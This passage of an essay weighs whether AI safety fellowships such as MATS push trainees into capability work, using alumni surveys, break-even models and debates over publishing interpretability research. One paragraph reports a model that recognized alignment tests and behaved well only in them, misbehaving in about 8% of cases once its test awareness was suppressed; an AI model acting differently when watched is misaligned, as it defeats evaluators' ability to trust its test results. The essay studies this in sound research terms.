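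None of the counts compares the alumni with similar people who did not attend. One respondent to the 2024 survey had left a job as a machine learning engineer and thought they would have become a better engineer by staying. Perhaps the program took this person away from capability work. Another said that a career in technical research would have been unlikely without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the good. Kidd has discussed the case for choosing some fellows at random, which would give a proper comparison group. Using the waiting list would be easier. MATS made about 120 offers for the summer of 2026 and put 63 more applicants on the list. Those who never got a place are probably similar enough to the fellows to make it worthwhile to compare the two groups' jobs in three years.

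### What can be inferred about interpretability trainees

Interpretability was a large part of MATS in its earlier years. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured it, and by January 2026 it made up 26% of the program. The 2024 survey covered earlier groups, and MATS says only that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to stay in research.

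If half of the 74 respondents had studied interpretability, the share of that half who reported capability work would be between zero and 8%. It would be zero if none of the three respondents who reported capability work had studied interpretability, and 8% (3 of 37) if all three had. The survey can't narrow this rough range, and it leaves out the alumni who never answered.

Clay's dataset gives a similar upper limit. Four of the nine fellowships (GovAI, Talos, IAPS and Tarbell) deal mainly with policy or journalism and account for 213 of the profiles. If all 30 people at frontier labs outside safety teams came from the other five programs, they would make up about 7% of those programs' alumni. Interpretability trainees probably take up capability work more often than the 4.5% average for all fellows, because that average includes policy and journalism fellows, who mostly lack the technical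 training for it.

The published data don't show whether interpretability fellows move into capabilities work more often than other technical trainees. Interpretability fellows have their own employers, including Goodfire and the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a count would class most of these jobs as safety. Trainees who tested models for dangerous abilities have different options. On the other hand, an interpretability researcher who understands transformers in detail may be more useful to an architecture team than someone who writes tests.

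### Some documented careers

Gabriel Wu's career is the kind the funders hope for. Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, on arriving at Harvard, and joined a group of seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such risks. The next winter Wu took part in REMIX, Redwood's interpretability bootcamp, then applied for an internship at Redwood, became director of Harvard's student AI safety group and worked with the Alignment Research Center. Wu now works on alignment at OpenAI, after several people argued for going there. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Wu gives much of the credit to older students who kept suggesting things to apply for, which made Wu more likely to do REMIX. A bootcamp is often one step among several, so it deserves only part of the credit for a career like this, or of the blame if Wu moved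 to a team outside alignment.

Before MATS, Marius Hobbhahn was already doing a doctorate in machine learning and had a grant for part-time safety research. Hobbhahn paused the doctorate, joined the program in early 2023, and left convinced that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. This led to Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn says "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Apollo tests models rather than studying their internals.

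Neel Nanda learned interpretability on the job instead of in a program. After studying at Cambridge, he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted an offer from the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of safety internships. He then took a job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah, a founder of the field, mentored him. His case shows that safety programs don't always draw on people who would otherwise have worked on AI.

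A Coefficient Giving staff member chose these examples to show that such work succeeds, and admits that they are somewhat cherry-picked. The 2023 survey behind them has a similar selection problem. In it, 7 of 329 respondents named REMIX or MLAB, Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, among the four main influences on their careers. But the respondents were already working on reducing catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so people who took a bootcamp and then went to work on capabilities had little chance of being included.

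Comparable accounts of named interpretability trainees who went into capability work are hard to find. The closest examples are the two anonymous alumni who mentioned pretraining at Anthropic, but MATS doesn't say what they had studied. The scarcity of accounts isn't strong evidence that such moves are rare, because programs advertise their successes and an engineer on a pretraining team has little reason to write a blog post about their earlier interpretability training.

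### Skills that carry over

Much of what interpretability trainees learn is useful to a capability team. In a course such as ARENA, they attach small pieces of code called hooks to a model to copy or overwrite its activations at a chosen layer. Engineers who make models cheaper to run use the same technique. For instance, to store activations in fewer bits, they need to know how large the values get, because a few extreme values can ruin the accuracy of all the others. Teams that train models also monitor activations, since values that keep growing from step to step can be a sign that a training run is about to fail.

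Building a transformer from scratch teaches people to recognize common bugs. If a coding mistake lets the model use later tokens when predicting the next one, it can copy the answer. Its training error is then misleadingly low, but it produces nonsense when it generates text. Someone who has made this mistake in a class will be suspicious of results that look too good, whether in a safety experiment or a commercial training run.

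The most general skill is running experiments. A researcher who disables an attention head has to keep everything else the same and check that the effect is larger than chance would produce. Testing a new architecture or a new mix of training data requires the same discipline. Kidd calls people who are good at this "iterators" and says safety organizations want to hire them more than anyone else. Capability teams presumably want to hire them too.

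Interpretability gives less practice in training large models, however, because its researchers mostly study models that others have trained. Kidd says researchers still do excellent work on open models some way behind the frontier. MATS budgets $12,000 of computing power per fellow, and most use far less. A frontier lab's pretraining team runs thousands of chips at once and has to deal with failing hardware, slow connections between chips and enormous amounts of data. A fellow who joins such a team would have to learn most of this on the job.

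In its 2026 analysis, MATS found that interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills when choosing fellows, whereas mentors in AI control, which tries to keep untrustworthy models from doing damage, cared more about software engineering. If capability teams mostly want strong engineers, interpretability fellows may be a slightly worse match for them than control fellows. But plenty of capability research is closer to science than to engineering, so the difference is probably small.

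Kidd expects coding agents to lower the technical skill people need to contribute to research, and expects managing people and AI systems to become more valuable. If so, a course that teaches someone to write a transformer by hand would be less useful to a capability team than it was in 2022. The ability to judge whether an experiment's results are meaningful should stay valuable for longer.

Programs also provide credentials. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 cited professional connections, and 21 cited a reference from their mentor. A stronger résumé helps with any employer, but a safety researcher's reference and contacts are more likely to lead to another safety job. This is one way a program can influence where its graduates work as well as how skilled they are. In the winter of 2023–24,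 mentors thought 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get an offer from a lab's safety team.

Pay draws people to the labs, but not necessarily to capability work. According to Kidd, safety teams at frontier labs pay as much as other teams there, and a junior engineer might earn around $350,000 a year. Kidd put research salaries at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though some other nonprofits pay much more. Someone who wants a lab salary can therefore earn it doing safety work, if the safety team has an opening. The risk of spillover is greater for people who want to work at a lab but can only get hired by a capability team.

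### Safety-minded people in capability teams

Some defenders of the programs argue that even these people do some good. MATS has said that if alumni go into pure capability work, it would still prefer them to care about safety, although it accepts that this must be weighed against the research ability they gained from the program. A pretraining engineer who knows the safety literature may notice a worrying behavior early or know whom to tell. They may also be quicker to change course if the evidence of danger grows.

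One objection is that jobs change people. An engineer whose colleagues, promotions and shares depend on better models has a strong incentive to conclude that better models are fine. MATS itself recognized that well-meaning young researchers at labs might drift from their values or find it hard to raise the alarm, and in 2024 it planned a workshop on safety culture in labs.

Its mentors in the winter of 2023–24 also rated how far each fellow's main aim was to reduce the risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 described someone who might switch focus entirely if safety work became too personally inconvenient. The ratings are reassuring about most fellows, but 15% scored 5 or below, which is more than the share in capability work in any of the counts.

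A critic objected that many of the mentors worked at frontier labs and were poor judges of whether a fellow was too attracted to those labs. MATS answered that mentors from labs gave lower scores on average than other mentors (7.3 compared with 8.0). Lower scores could mean stricter mentors or less committed fellows, and the critic thought the second much more likely. Of the fellows who scored 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. If the critic is right, the fellows with the best connections to frontier labs are the most likely to drift.

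How much good a safety-minded engineer does also depends on who would otherwise have had the job. If the lab would have hired someone equally able, its models improve at the same speed either way, and even a little extra caution is a gain. If good candidates are scarce, the lab gets work it would not otherwise have had. The salaries suggest good candidates are fairly scarce, although a graduate fresh from a fellowship is easier to replace than an experienced researcher.

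There is very little direct evidence for the optimistic view. Such evidence might be a case in which an engineer with safety training persuaded a capability team to delay a model or fix a problem. The one relevant case MATS has described is the alumnus who left a capability team for safety work as soon as possible. That suggests people who take such jobs can return to safety work, but it doesn't show whether they make capability work safer while they are there.

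## How large the spillover is beside mainstream machine learning

If one in ten MATS alumni does capability work, which is the highest estimate available, that is about 45 people. Defenders of the training programs argue that 45 people can't matter much to an industry that employs many thousands, while each alumnus who goes into safety joins a field small enough for one more researcher to make a difference. Testing this argument requires the sizes of the two fields and some way to compare a safety researcher's contribution with a capability researcher's.

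### The size of each field

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The count behind the 2025 figure includes about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The organizations it classes under interpretability employ about 120 people, 40 of them at Anthropic. The count leaves out many academics and Chinese groups, and it lists 10 people at CHAI, though a researcher there would have listed 18. It also overstates the number of people at a few broad policy institutes. The true total is probably higher, perhaps by half.

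Capability researchers are harder to count. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, but that includes salespeople, lawyers and safety researchers. If a third of them worked on making models better, Anthropic alone would have about 1,700 capability researchers, more than the entire safety field in the 2025 count. A total of 10,000 seems reasonable once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese companies are included, though it could easily be twice that.

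Academic machine learning is larger still. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. For its December 2026 meeting, it chose 102 workshops from 477 proposals (NeurIPS, 2026). If each of the 120 or so fellows in a MATS cohort published a paper at a conference of that size, their papers would make up little more than 2% of the total. However, most conference papers never influence a frontier model, so the share of papers is a weaker measure of spillover than the share of people at the labs.

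The training programs are growing quickly. MATS has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow tenfold again, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows across all programs in 2026.

Two thousand fellows is more than three times the 600 technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. Kidd says the field grows by 25% a year, which would mean about 150 new jobs a year, or 300 if the count missed half the field. Some fellows attend more than one program, and many are students who go back to their degrees. Even so, most of the 2,000 can't be going straight into technical safety jobs. MATS is one of the most selective programs, with places for about 4% of its applicants in the summer of 2025, so its ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities may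 be much higher than average.

### Whether the trainees would have worked in AI anyway

In 2023, critics accused programs like MATS of drawing people into machine learning who would otherwise have stayed out. Kidd (2023) replied in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that most participants would have gone into AI regardless. The median MATS scholar was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and in places where people already discussed AI safety. It also paid much less than an industry internship and expected applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk, which should have put off people who mainly wanted a job at a lab.

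This argument is convincing for someone halfway through a doctorate in machine learning. It is less convincing for a physicist or mathematician, who might otherwise have gone into finance, as Neel Nanda nearly did, and weaker still for courses that take beginners. Kidd pointed out that Redwood's MLAB bootcamp did not require participants to know the safety arguments.

The same facts also reduce the credit MATS deserves. A student who already reads safety forums, knows the arguments and accepts a low stipend might well have found a way into safety research without MATS. If Kidd is right that the program changed few people's field, it may not have changed many people's specialty either. But anyone it did move from capability work to safety counts twice, as one fewer capability researcher and one more safety researcher.

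### Weighing the hires

Kidd's second reply was that one more median MATS scholar in safety offsets 5 to 10 more median capability researchers. Kidd argued that most capability researchers work on things like image generation that do little to bring dangerous AI closer, and that safety has more easy discoveries left to make. MATS would therefore do far more good than harm even if each cohort produced one to five capability researchers, which Kidd thought very unlikely.

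The estimate has since risen. In the March 2026 discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the person from MATS who gave the 8-to-1 ratio, probably Kidd, put the figure closer to 100 but added that 10 "isn't crazy". This number is the break-even ratio, *r*: how many added capability researchers it takes to cancel the good done by one added safety researcher. If a program produces *S* safety hires and *C* capability hires, and a share *q* of the capability hires would not otherwise have been there, then

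balance = *rS* − *qC*

If a program produces eight safety hires and one capability hire, with *q* = 1 and *r* = 10, it gains 80 and loses 1, measured in units of the harm done by one added capability researcher. With *r* = 100 it gains 800. The net effect is negative only if *r* is below 1/8, which would mean that eight safety researchers together do less good than one capability researcher does harm.

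The formula favors the programs, because it discounts capability hires who would have been there anyway but gives full credit for every safety hire. A fairer version multiplies *S* by *p*, the share of safety hires who would not otherwise be in safety. The balance is then zero when

*r* = *qC* / (*pS*)

80,000 Hours makes a similar adjustment for BlueDot Impact. Nearly 1,000 people who took its courses now have full-time safety jobs. If the courses made each of them only 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for about 100 of those careers. The table applies the same 10% to MATS and also includes an estimate using a stricter definition of safety work.

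| Assumptions | *S* | *C* | *p* | *q* | *r* at which the balance is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS's ratio of 8 to 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Only a tenth of safety hires are due to the program | 8 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Half the safety hires mainly improve products | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both of these | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Both, and only a tenth of capability hires are due to the program | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.25 |

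Only the fourth row gives a negative balance at *r* = 10. In that row, MATS has ten times as much influence on people who go into capabilities as on people who go into safety, which is implausible for a program that selects and trains for safety. If *p* and *q* are about equal, they cancel, and the result depends on how one classifies the jobs.

Another weakness is that Kidd's 2023 comparison was between a MATS scholar and a "median" capability researcher. Alumni who go into capability work passed the same selection as other MATS scholars, and the one clear case in the 2024 survey was on Anthropic's pretraining team, not making an image generator. If such a person does as much for capabilities as ten median researchers, the first row's break-even point rises from 0.125 to 1.25, which is still well below 10.

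The margin matters because *r* is a guess by Kidd, whose organization depends on it being large. The guess rose at least tenfold in three years, and Kidd has not published a calculation behind either figure. *r* could also be negative. One commenter in the March discussion argued that much alignment research makes today's models behave well enough to speed up capabilities, without leading to methods that would still work on far more powerful systems. If that were true of most safety research, a program's safety hires would add to the harm done by its capability hires instead of offsetting it. The commenter no longer believes the extreme version of this argument. Another participant thought most current alignment work is useless, as most work in any field is. If so, the value of *S* comes from a few people, and an average over eight hires is not very informative.

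### Where a ratio of 10 or 100 could come from

A simple model gives a rough check on Kidd's numbers. Suppose the harm of faster capability research is that dangerous AI arrives sooner and leaves less time for safety work. There are *N* capability researchers and *M* safety researchers, and dangerous AI is *T* years away. One more capability researcher enlarges the workforce by 1/*N*. Progress speeds up by less than that, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computing power. If *ε* is the fraction that gets through, the wait shortens by about *εT*/*N*, and each of the *M* safety researchers loses that much time. One more safety researcher adds *T* years of work. The break-even ratio is therefore

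*r* = *T* / (*M* × *εT*/*N*) = *N* / (*εM*)

One participant in an older forum debate guessed that 10% more capability researchers would speed up progress by about 3%, which gives *ε* = 0.3. With 10,000 capability researchers and 1,100 people in safety, *r* is then about 30. If every added researcher counted in full (*ε* = 1), *r* would be about 9. An *r* of 100 requires either an *ε* of 0.09 or a capability field more than three times as large. The 2023 estimate is therefore easy to defend, and the 2026 one looks high but possible.

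In the model, all safety work is equally useful, and time matters only because safety researchers can use it. Governments also need time to pass laws and reach agreements, and hiring more researchers doesn't give them that time. Accounting for this need would lower *r*, though it is hard to say by how much.

In the model, *r* also falls as the safety field grows, because each lost day then means losing more safety work. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that if ChatGPT had come out a year or two later, the extra safety research would have been insignificant, since so few people worked on it. With 1,100 people in the field, losing a year now means losing 1,100 person-years of work. However, 80,000 Hours reports that the AI industry is growing even faster than the safety field, which pushes *r* back up.

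### Adding the effect of ideas

So far the calculation treats safety researchers as if their work had no effect on capabilities, but H3 and the probes used in training are cases where it did. To include this, subtract a term *I* for the capability gains that come out of the trainees' own research:

balance = *rpS* − *qC* − *I*

The participant who guessed the 3% also guessed that if 10% of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. By that estimate, a safety researcher advances capabilities at most a third as much as a capability researcher. For eight safety hires, *I* is then at most 8/3, or about 2.7, while the single capability hire contributes 1. The safety researchers' work could therefore cause much more of the spillover than the alumni who leave, but the published surveys of alumni can't show this. At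 that upper limit for *I*, the break-even ratio in the first row of the table rises from 0.125 to about 0.46.

An average like this could miss a rare, very large discovery. If 96 people in a MATS cohort of 120 go into safety and 12 into capabilities, then with *r* = 10 and *p* = *q* = 1, the balance before counting ideas is 960 − 12, or 948 capability careers. At ten years per career, that is 9,480 researcher-years. A finding that saved all 10,000 capability researchers a month of work would be worth about 830 researcher-years, so more than eleven such findings per cohort would be needed to cancel the benefit. With *r* = 1, the balance is only 840 researcher-years, and one such finding would nearly cancel it.

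Hobbhahn and Chan's imagined breakthrough, which makes transformers ten times cheaper to train, would be a much larger spillover. If the field would otherwise have taken two more years to reach it, the breakthrough would be worth 20,000 researcher-years, about twice the benefit of the whole cohort at *r* = 10. A 47% chance of each cohort making such a discovery would cancel that benefit on average. At *r* = 1, a chance of about 4% would be enough.

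No breakthrough of that size has come out of interpretability. The best candidate, H3, has had only a modest lasting effect. A 47% chance per cohort is therefore far too high. A 4% chance is harder to rule out, because it would mean one breakthrough in about 25 cohorts, and MATS has run only ten.

RLHF is the one idea from safety research that clearly had a large effect. Kidd gives about even odds that it advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thinks somebody else would soon have developed it. If it brought useful assistants forward by a year, and the field had been as large then as it is now, its effect would have equaled 10,000 researcher-years of work. A single MATS cohort would then roughly offset RLHF, which is hard to believe. Either *r* = 10 is too high, or it is wrong to assume that all 96 safety hires stay for ten years and would have done nothing for safety otherwise. The programs'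 benefits are therefore probably easier to exaggerate than their harms.

### Why a better ratio doesn't slow capability work

In the March discussion, one participant defended the programs with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 people into each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The participant considered it very pessimistic to assume that half the graduates would go into capabilities.

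But the number of capability researchers has gone up by 5%. With *ε* = 0.3, progress is 1.5% faster, so if dangerous AI was five years away, it arrives about 27 days earlier. By then, 1,500 safety researchers have done 48% more work than 1,000 would have done in the full five years. That is a good trade if the problem can be divided among many people. If each important result depends on the last, the extra people help much less and the lost month matters more. MATS has said that it tries to have as much safety research done in parallel as is prudent, and that slower, more careful work would make sense if there were more time.

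The ratio of capability researchers to safety researchers can also improve when things get worse. Adding 5,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers to the same starting numbers lowers it from 10:1 to 7.5:1. Yet progress would be about 15% faster and dangerous AI would arrive nearly eight months sooner, so someone who thinks the world mainly needs more time has no reason to be reassured by the lower ratio.

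MATS's actual numbers are much smaller. About 45 of its alumni work on capabilities, which would be 0.45% of a field of 10,000. With *ε* = 0.3, they speed up progress by about 0.14%, or half a day for every year they work. If only a third of them would otherwise have stayed out of capability work, the speedup attributable to MATS is about four hours a year. Around 357 of its 446 alumni (80%) work in safety, equal to about a third of the safety field in the 2025 count.

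Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, December 2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On the pessimistic assumption that none of the 45 alumni would have been in capability work anyway, their work would offset that postponement in about five years. The two estimates come from different models, so the comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Both effects are small, but the alumni's is not negligible next to a delay that a leading lab presented as a serious safety measure.

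### The labs that the safety community helped to found

The harm is much larger if one counts the frontier labs. According to another comment in the March discussion, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely speaking, from efforts to build up the field concerned with catastrophic risks. The commenter wrote that, counting the labs, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far, though it isn't clear that the labs should be counted.

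If we count all 5,000 of Anthropic's employees as a harm of field-building and all 1,100 people in safety as a benefit, the break-even ratio is 5,000/1,100, or about 4.5. That is just below Kidd's 2023 range of 5 to 10. Including OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably push it above 10. The calculation overstates the harm, since most of these employees don't do capability research and many would otherwise have worked for another technology company. But it also leaves out the effect of adding a strong competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

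The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the post replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs must also credit it for nearly everything people now do about catastrophic risk. The grantmaker thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks somewhat later but with less awareness of them, and that the extra time would not have made up for this. Someone else replied that the community's long public record of worrying about AI gives it influence now that the subject matters to everyone. This person thought it quite plausible, but not obvious, that the overall effect had been negative.

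It's fair to count both sides equally broadly, but that doesn't settle which is larger, because nobody knows how AI would have developed without these labs. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that some people think the safety field has done mostly harm, for example by drawing attention to how much money AI could make.

The claim has little direct bearing on the interpretability programs, which began in late 2021 or later, when all three labs already existed. The grantmaker also expects much less acceleration in the future than in the past, because AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere. That argument is convincing for ordinary hires, who join a field of 10,000 or more people, but less so for founders, since one unusual graduate can start a company that hires thousands. In late 2025 a defender of MATS knew of only two startups from the safety community that sold training environments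 to AI companies, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. A critic answered that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

### When AI does part of the research

All these calculations measure research by the number of people doing it, which is becoming a worse measure. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers now write code faster and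 run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to speed up less than that because research has other bottlenecks.

The simplest effect of AI doing more research is that each person's share of it shrinks. If AI leads 26% of the work everywhere, 45 people who were 0.45% of the workforce account for about 0.33% of the research. If AI led 90%, they would account for 0.045%. But people and AI systems don't yet do the same jobs. According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and someone who does this for a large team of agents has more influence than a researcher had before. A program graduate who gets a junior programming job at a lab will probably have less influence than in 2023, while one who ends up directing research will probably have more.

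AI labor can also do safety research, as OpenAI points out, but the labs decide how much of it to use for that. Suppose they used nearly all of it for capabilities, giving that side the equivalent of 100,000 researchers while safety stayed at 1,100. In the model above, *r* would rise from 30 to about 300. The case for training one more safety researcher rather than one more capability researcher would look ten times stronger, but how the labs divided their computing power would matter far more than either person.

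Automation makes ideas more important relative to careers. If people's research matters for three more years rather than ten, the benefit of the MATS cohort at *r* = 10 shrinks from 9,480 researcher-years to 2,844. A 14% chance of a breakthrough worth 20,000 researcher-years would then be enough to cancel that benefit, down from 47%. Agents may also make such a breakthrough more likely. The induction-head finding took nine months to become H3, and many published findings never get that far because nobody has time to try them. A lab with thousands of agents can try far more.

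The programs may also have less time to produce useful researchers. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems in research ability. Others replied that newcomers can use the same systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, and that many do useful work within a year of getting involved. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so someone who begins a fellowship in early 2027 would have little more than a year before then.

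## Whether to restrict what is published or taught

The spillover documented so far is modest, but future spillover may be larger. If interpretability has added little to capabilities because its methods are still weak, stronger methods should help capability researchers as well as safety researchers. People who take this argument seriously have proposed limits on what researchers work on, what they publish and whom the programs train.

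### Why success could bring more spillover

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan argued that the more useful a finding is for safety, the more useful it is for capabilities. They also warned that five harmless papers are little evidence that a sixth will be harmless, because a few findings have most of the effect. Nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet.

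Lucius Bushnaq guessed that proper alignment requires being able to write something like GPT-2 by hand. He thought that much insight would be dangerous because researchers had found today's architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork, and he saw little sign that these designs were getting the most out of their hardware and data. In the comments, someone who was probably Bushnaq compared the field to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights favor safety, and expected the answer to become clear only years after publication.

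In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to matter for safety, it would first come across serious capability improvements, and would have to start working in private before it found them.

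The claim about timing does more to justify restrictions than the claim about proportion. Suppose a method with usefulness *u* does *su* of good for safety and *cu* of harm through capabilities. The balance is

(*s* − *c*) × *u*

With *s* = 10 and *c* = 1, a method with *u* = 1 has a balance of 9, and one ten times as useful has a balance of 90. If publishing weak methods does more good than harm, on this assumption publishing strong ones does too, by a wider margin. Restrictions make sense only if the harm grows faster than the good or arrives sooner. Soares argues that it arrives sooner. A company can use an efficient new architecture at once, but the insight behind it may need years of further work before it makes anyone safer.

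A comment on Soares's essay gives another reason to expect more spillover. It says that most advances had come from changing an architecture and keeping whatever worked, but each trial costs more as models grow, so companies may turn to interpretability for hints about what to try.

Several researchers whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted were less worried. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, favored publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He thought the danger was such a low priority that people who objected were probably applying a moral rule rather than weighing consequences. Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right category to single out, because other basic research on how networks learn carries the same risk. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, and he thought it might be especially important to publish those.

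Neel Nanda accepted much of the premise. If researchers ever really understood a system, he expected this to help safety and capabilities in fairly correlated ways, though with a far better balance between the two than most capability work. He thought the field should plan for success, because if it stayed as bad at interpretability as it was in 2023, its members should do something else. He thought the interesting question was which research directions help capabilities much more than alignment.

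### Whether interpretability has become strong enough to test this

Nanda's team has since lowered its ambitions. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that he expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains that the team was disappointed by its own and others' progress toward reverse-engineering whole networks. Sparse autoencoders still made significant errors when reconstructing activations, with no sign that these would go away. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Nanda, writes that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

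Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable check.

The DeepMind team's main example of useful work came from Lindsey's group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, because it had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. The researchers made a steering vector for this test awareness from a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

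This took far less understanding than Bushnaq described, and a capability team would have little use for a vector that makes a model less aware of being tested. Interpretability can therefore become more useful for safety without a matching gain for capabilities. But the vector fixed a test and did not align the model, so it is not evidence against Bushnaq's view of what alignment requires.

The ambitious version of the field gained support in the autumn of 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He did not yet understand the remaining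 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tools, so not all of the difference is progress, and Cammarata says the exact percentage depends on what counts as a single job.

The Goodfire researcher thinks the field has misread its most famous examples. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars has long been a standard illustration of superposition, but it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they developed step by step. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

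Two weeks after his colleagues at Goodfire published their technical companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the same name, "John", in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Part 2 found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

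Skeptics think the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Christopher Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

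Scale is also a problem. In tests of open models, inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token and the smallest needs 14,000, although the largest needs a smaller share of its total. Even if every neuron had a one-line description, a full account of one predicted word would be twenty times as long in the larger model. Testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques work on unpublished architectures, although at least some of the work probably carries over.

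If Cammarata is right, understanding superposition is less likely to make transformers much more efficient, a breakthrough Hobbhahn and Chan imagined, because a network that does little packing has little to gain from packing better. Another result in the essay is less reassuring. Cammarata's early work on InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he added architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. This reverses Casper's usual trade-off. Illegible neurons may be a sign of poor learning, in which case an engineer could use them to find the parts of a network that need improvement.

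It is too early to check whether anyone will. H3 came out nine months after the paper on induction heads, and Cammarata's essay is less than two months old. Most of the spillover that has grown since 2023 came from using probes and steering in training, which requires far less understanding than either Bushnaq or Cammarata had in mind.

### Choosing projects with little capability use

Nanda considered the choice of research much more important than any rule about publication. He thought that if publishing a project would do net harm, the researcher could probably have found a better one. He suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Casper similarly thought it often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that people who do it anyway should have no financial stake in the result.

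This safeguard prevents leaks as well as deliberate publication because the result is never produced. But it depends on foresight. The induction-head paper would have passed Nanda's test easily, because it taught researchers a great deal about transformers. The test catches obvious cases, such as a trick that speeds up training without explaining anything.

A stricter test would also rule out projects that safety researchers want. Nanda made exceptions for studying superposition, which he thought well worth the risk, and for interpretability-assisted RLHF. Both could improve capabilities, and Goodfire's "intentional design" is similar to interpretability-assisted RLHF. If everyone who cared about safety avoided such projects, companies would still pursue them, but fewer people working on them would be looking for ways they might go wrong.

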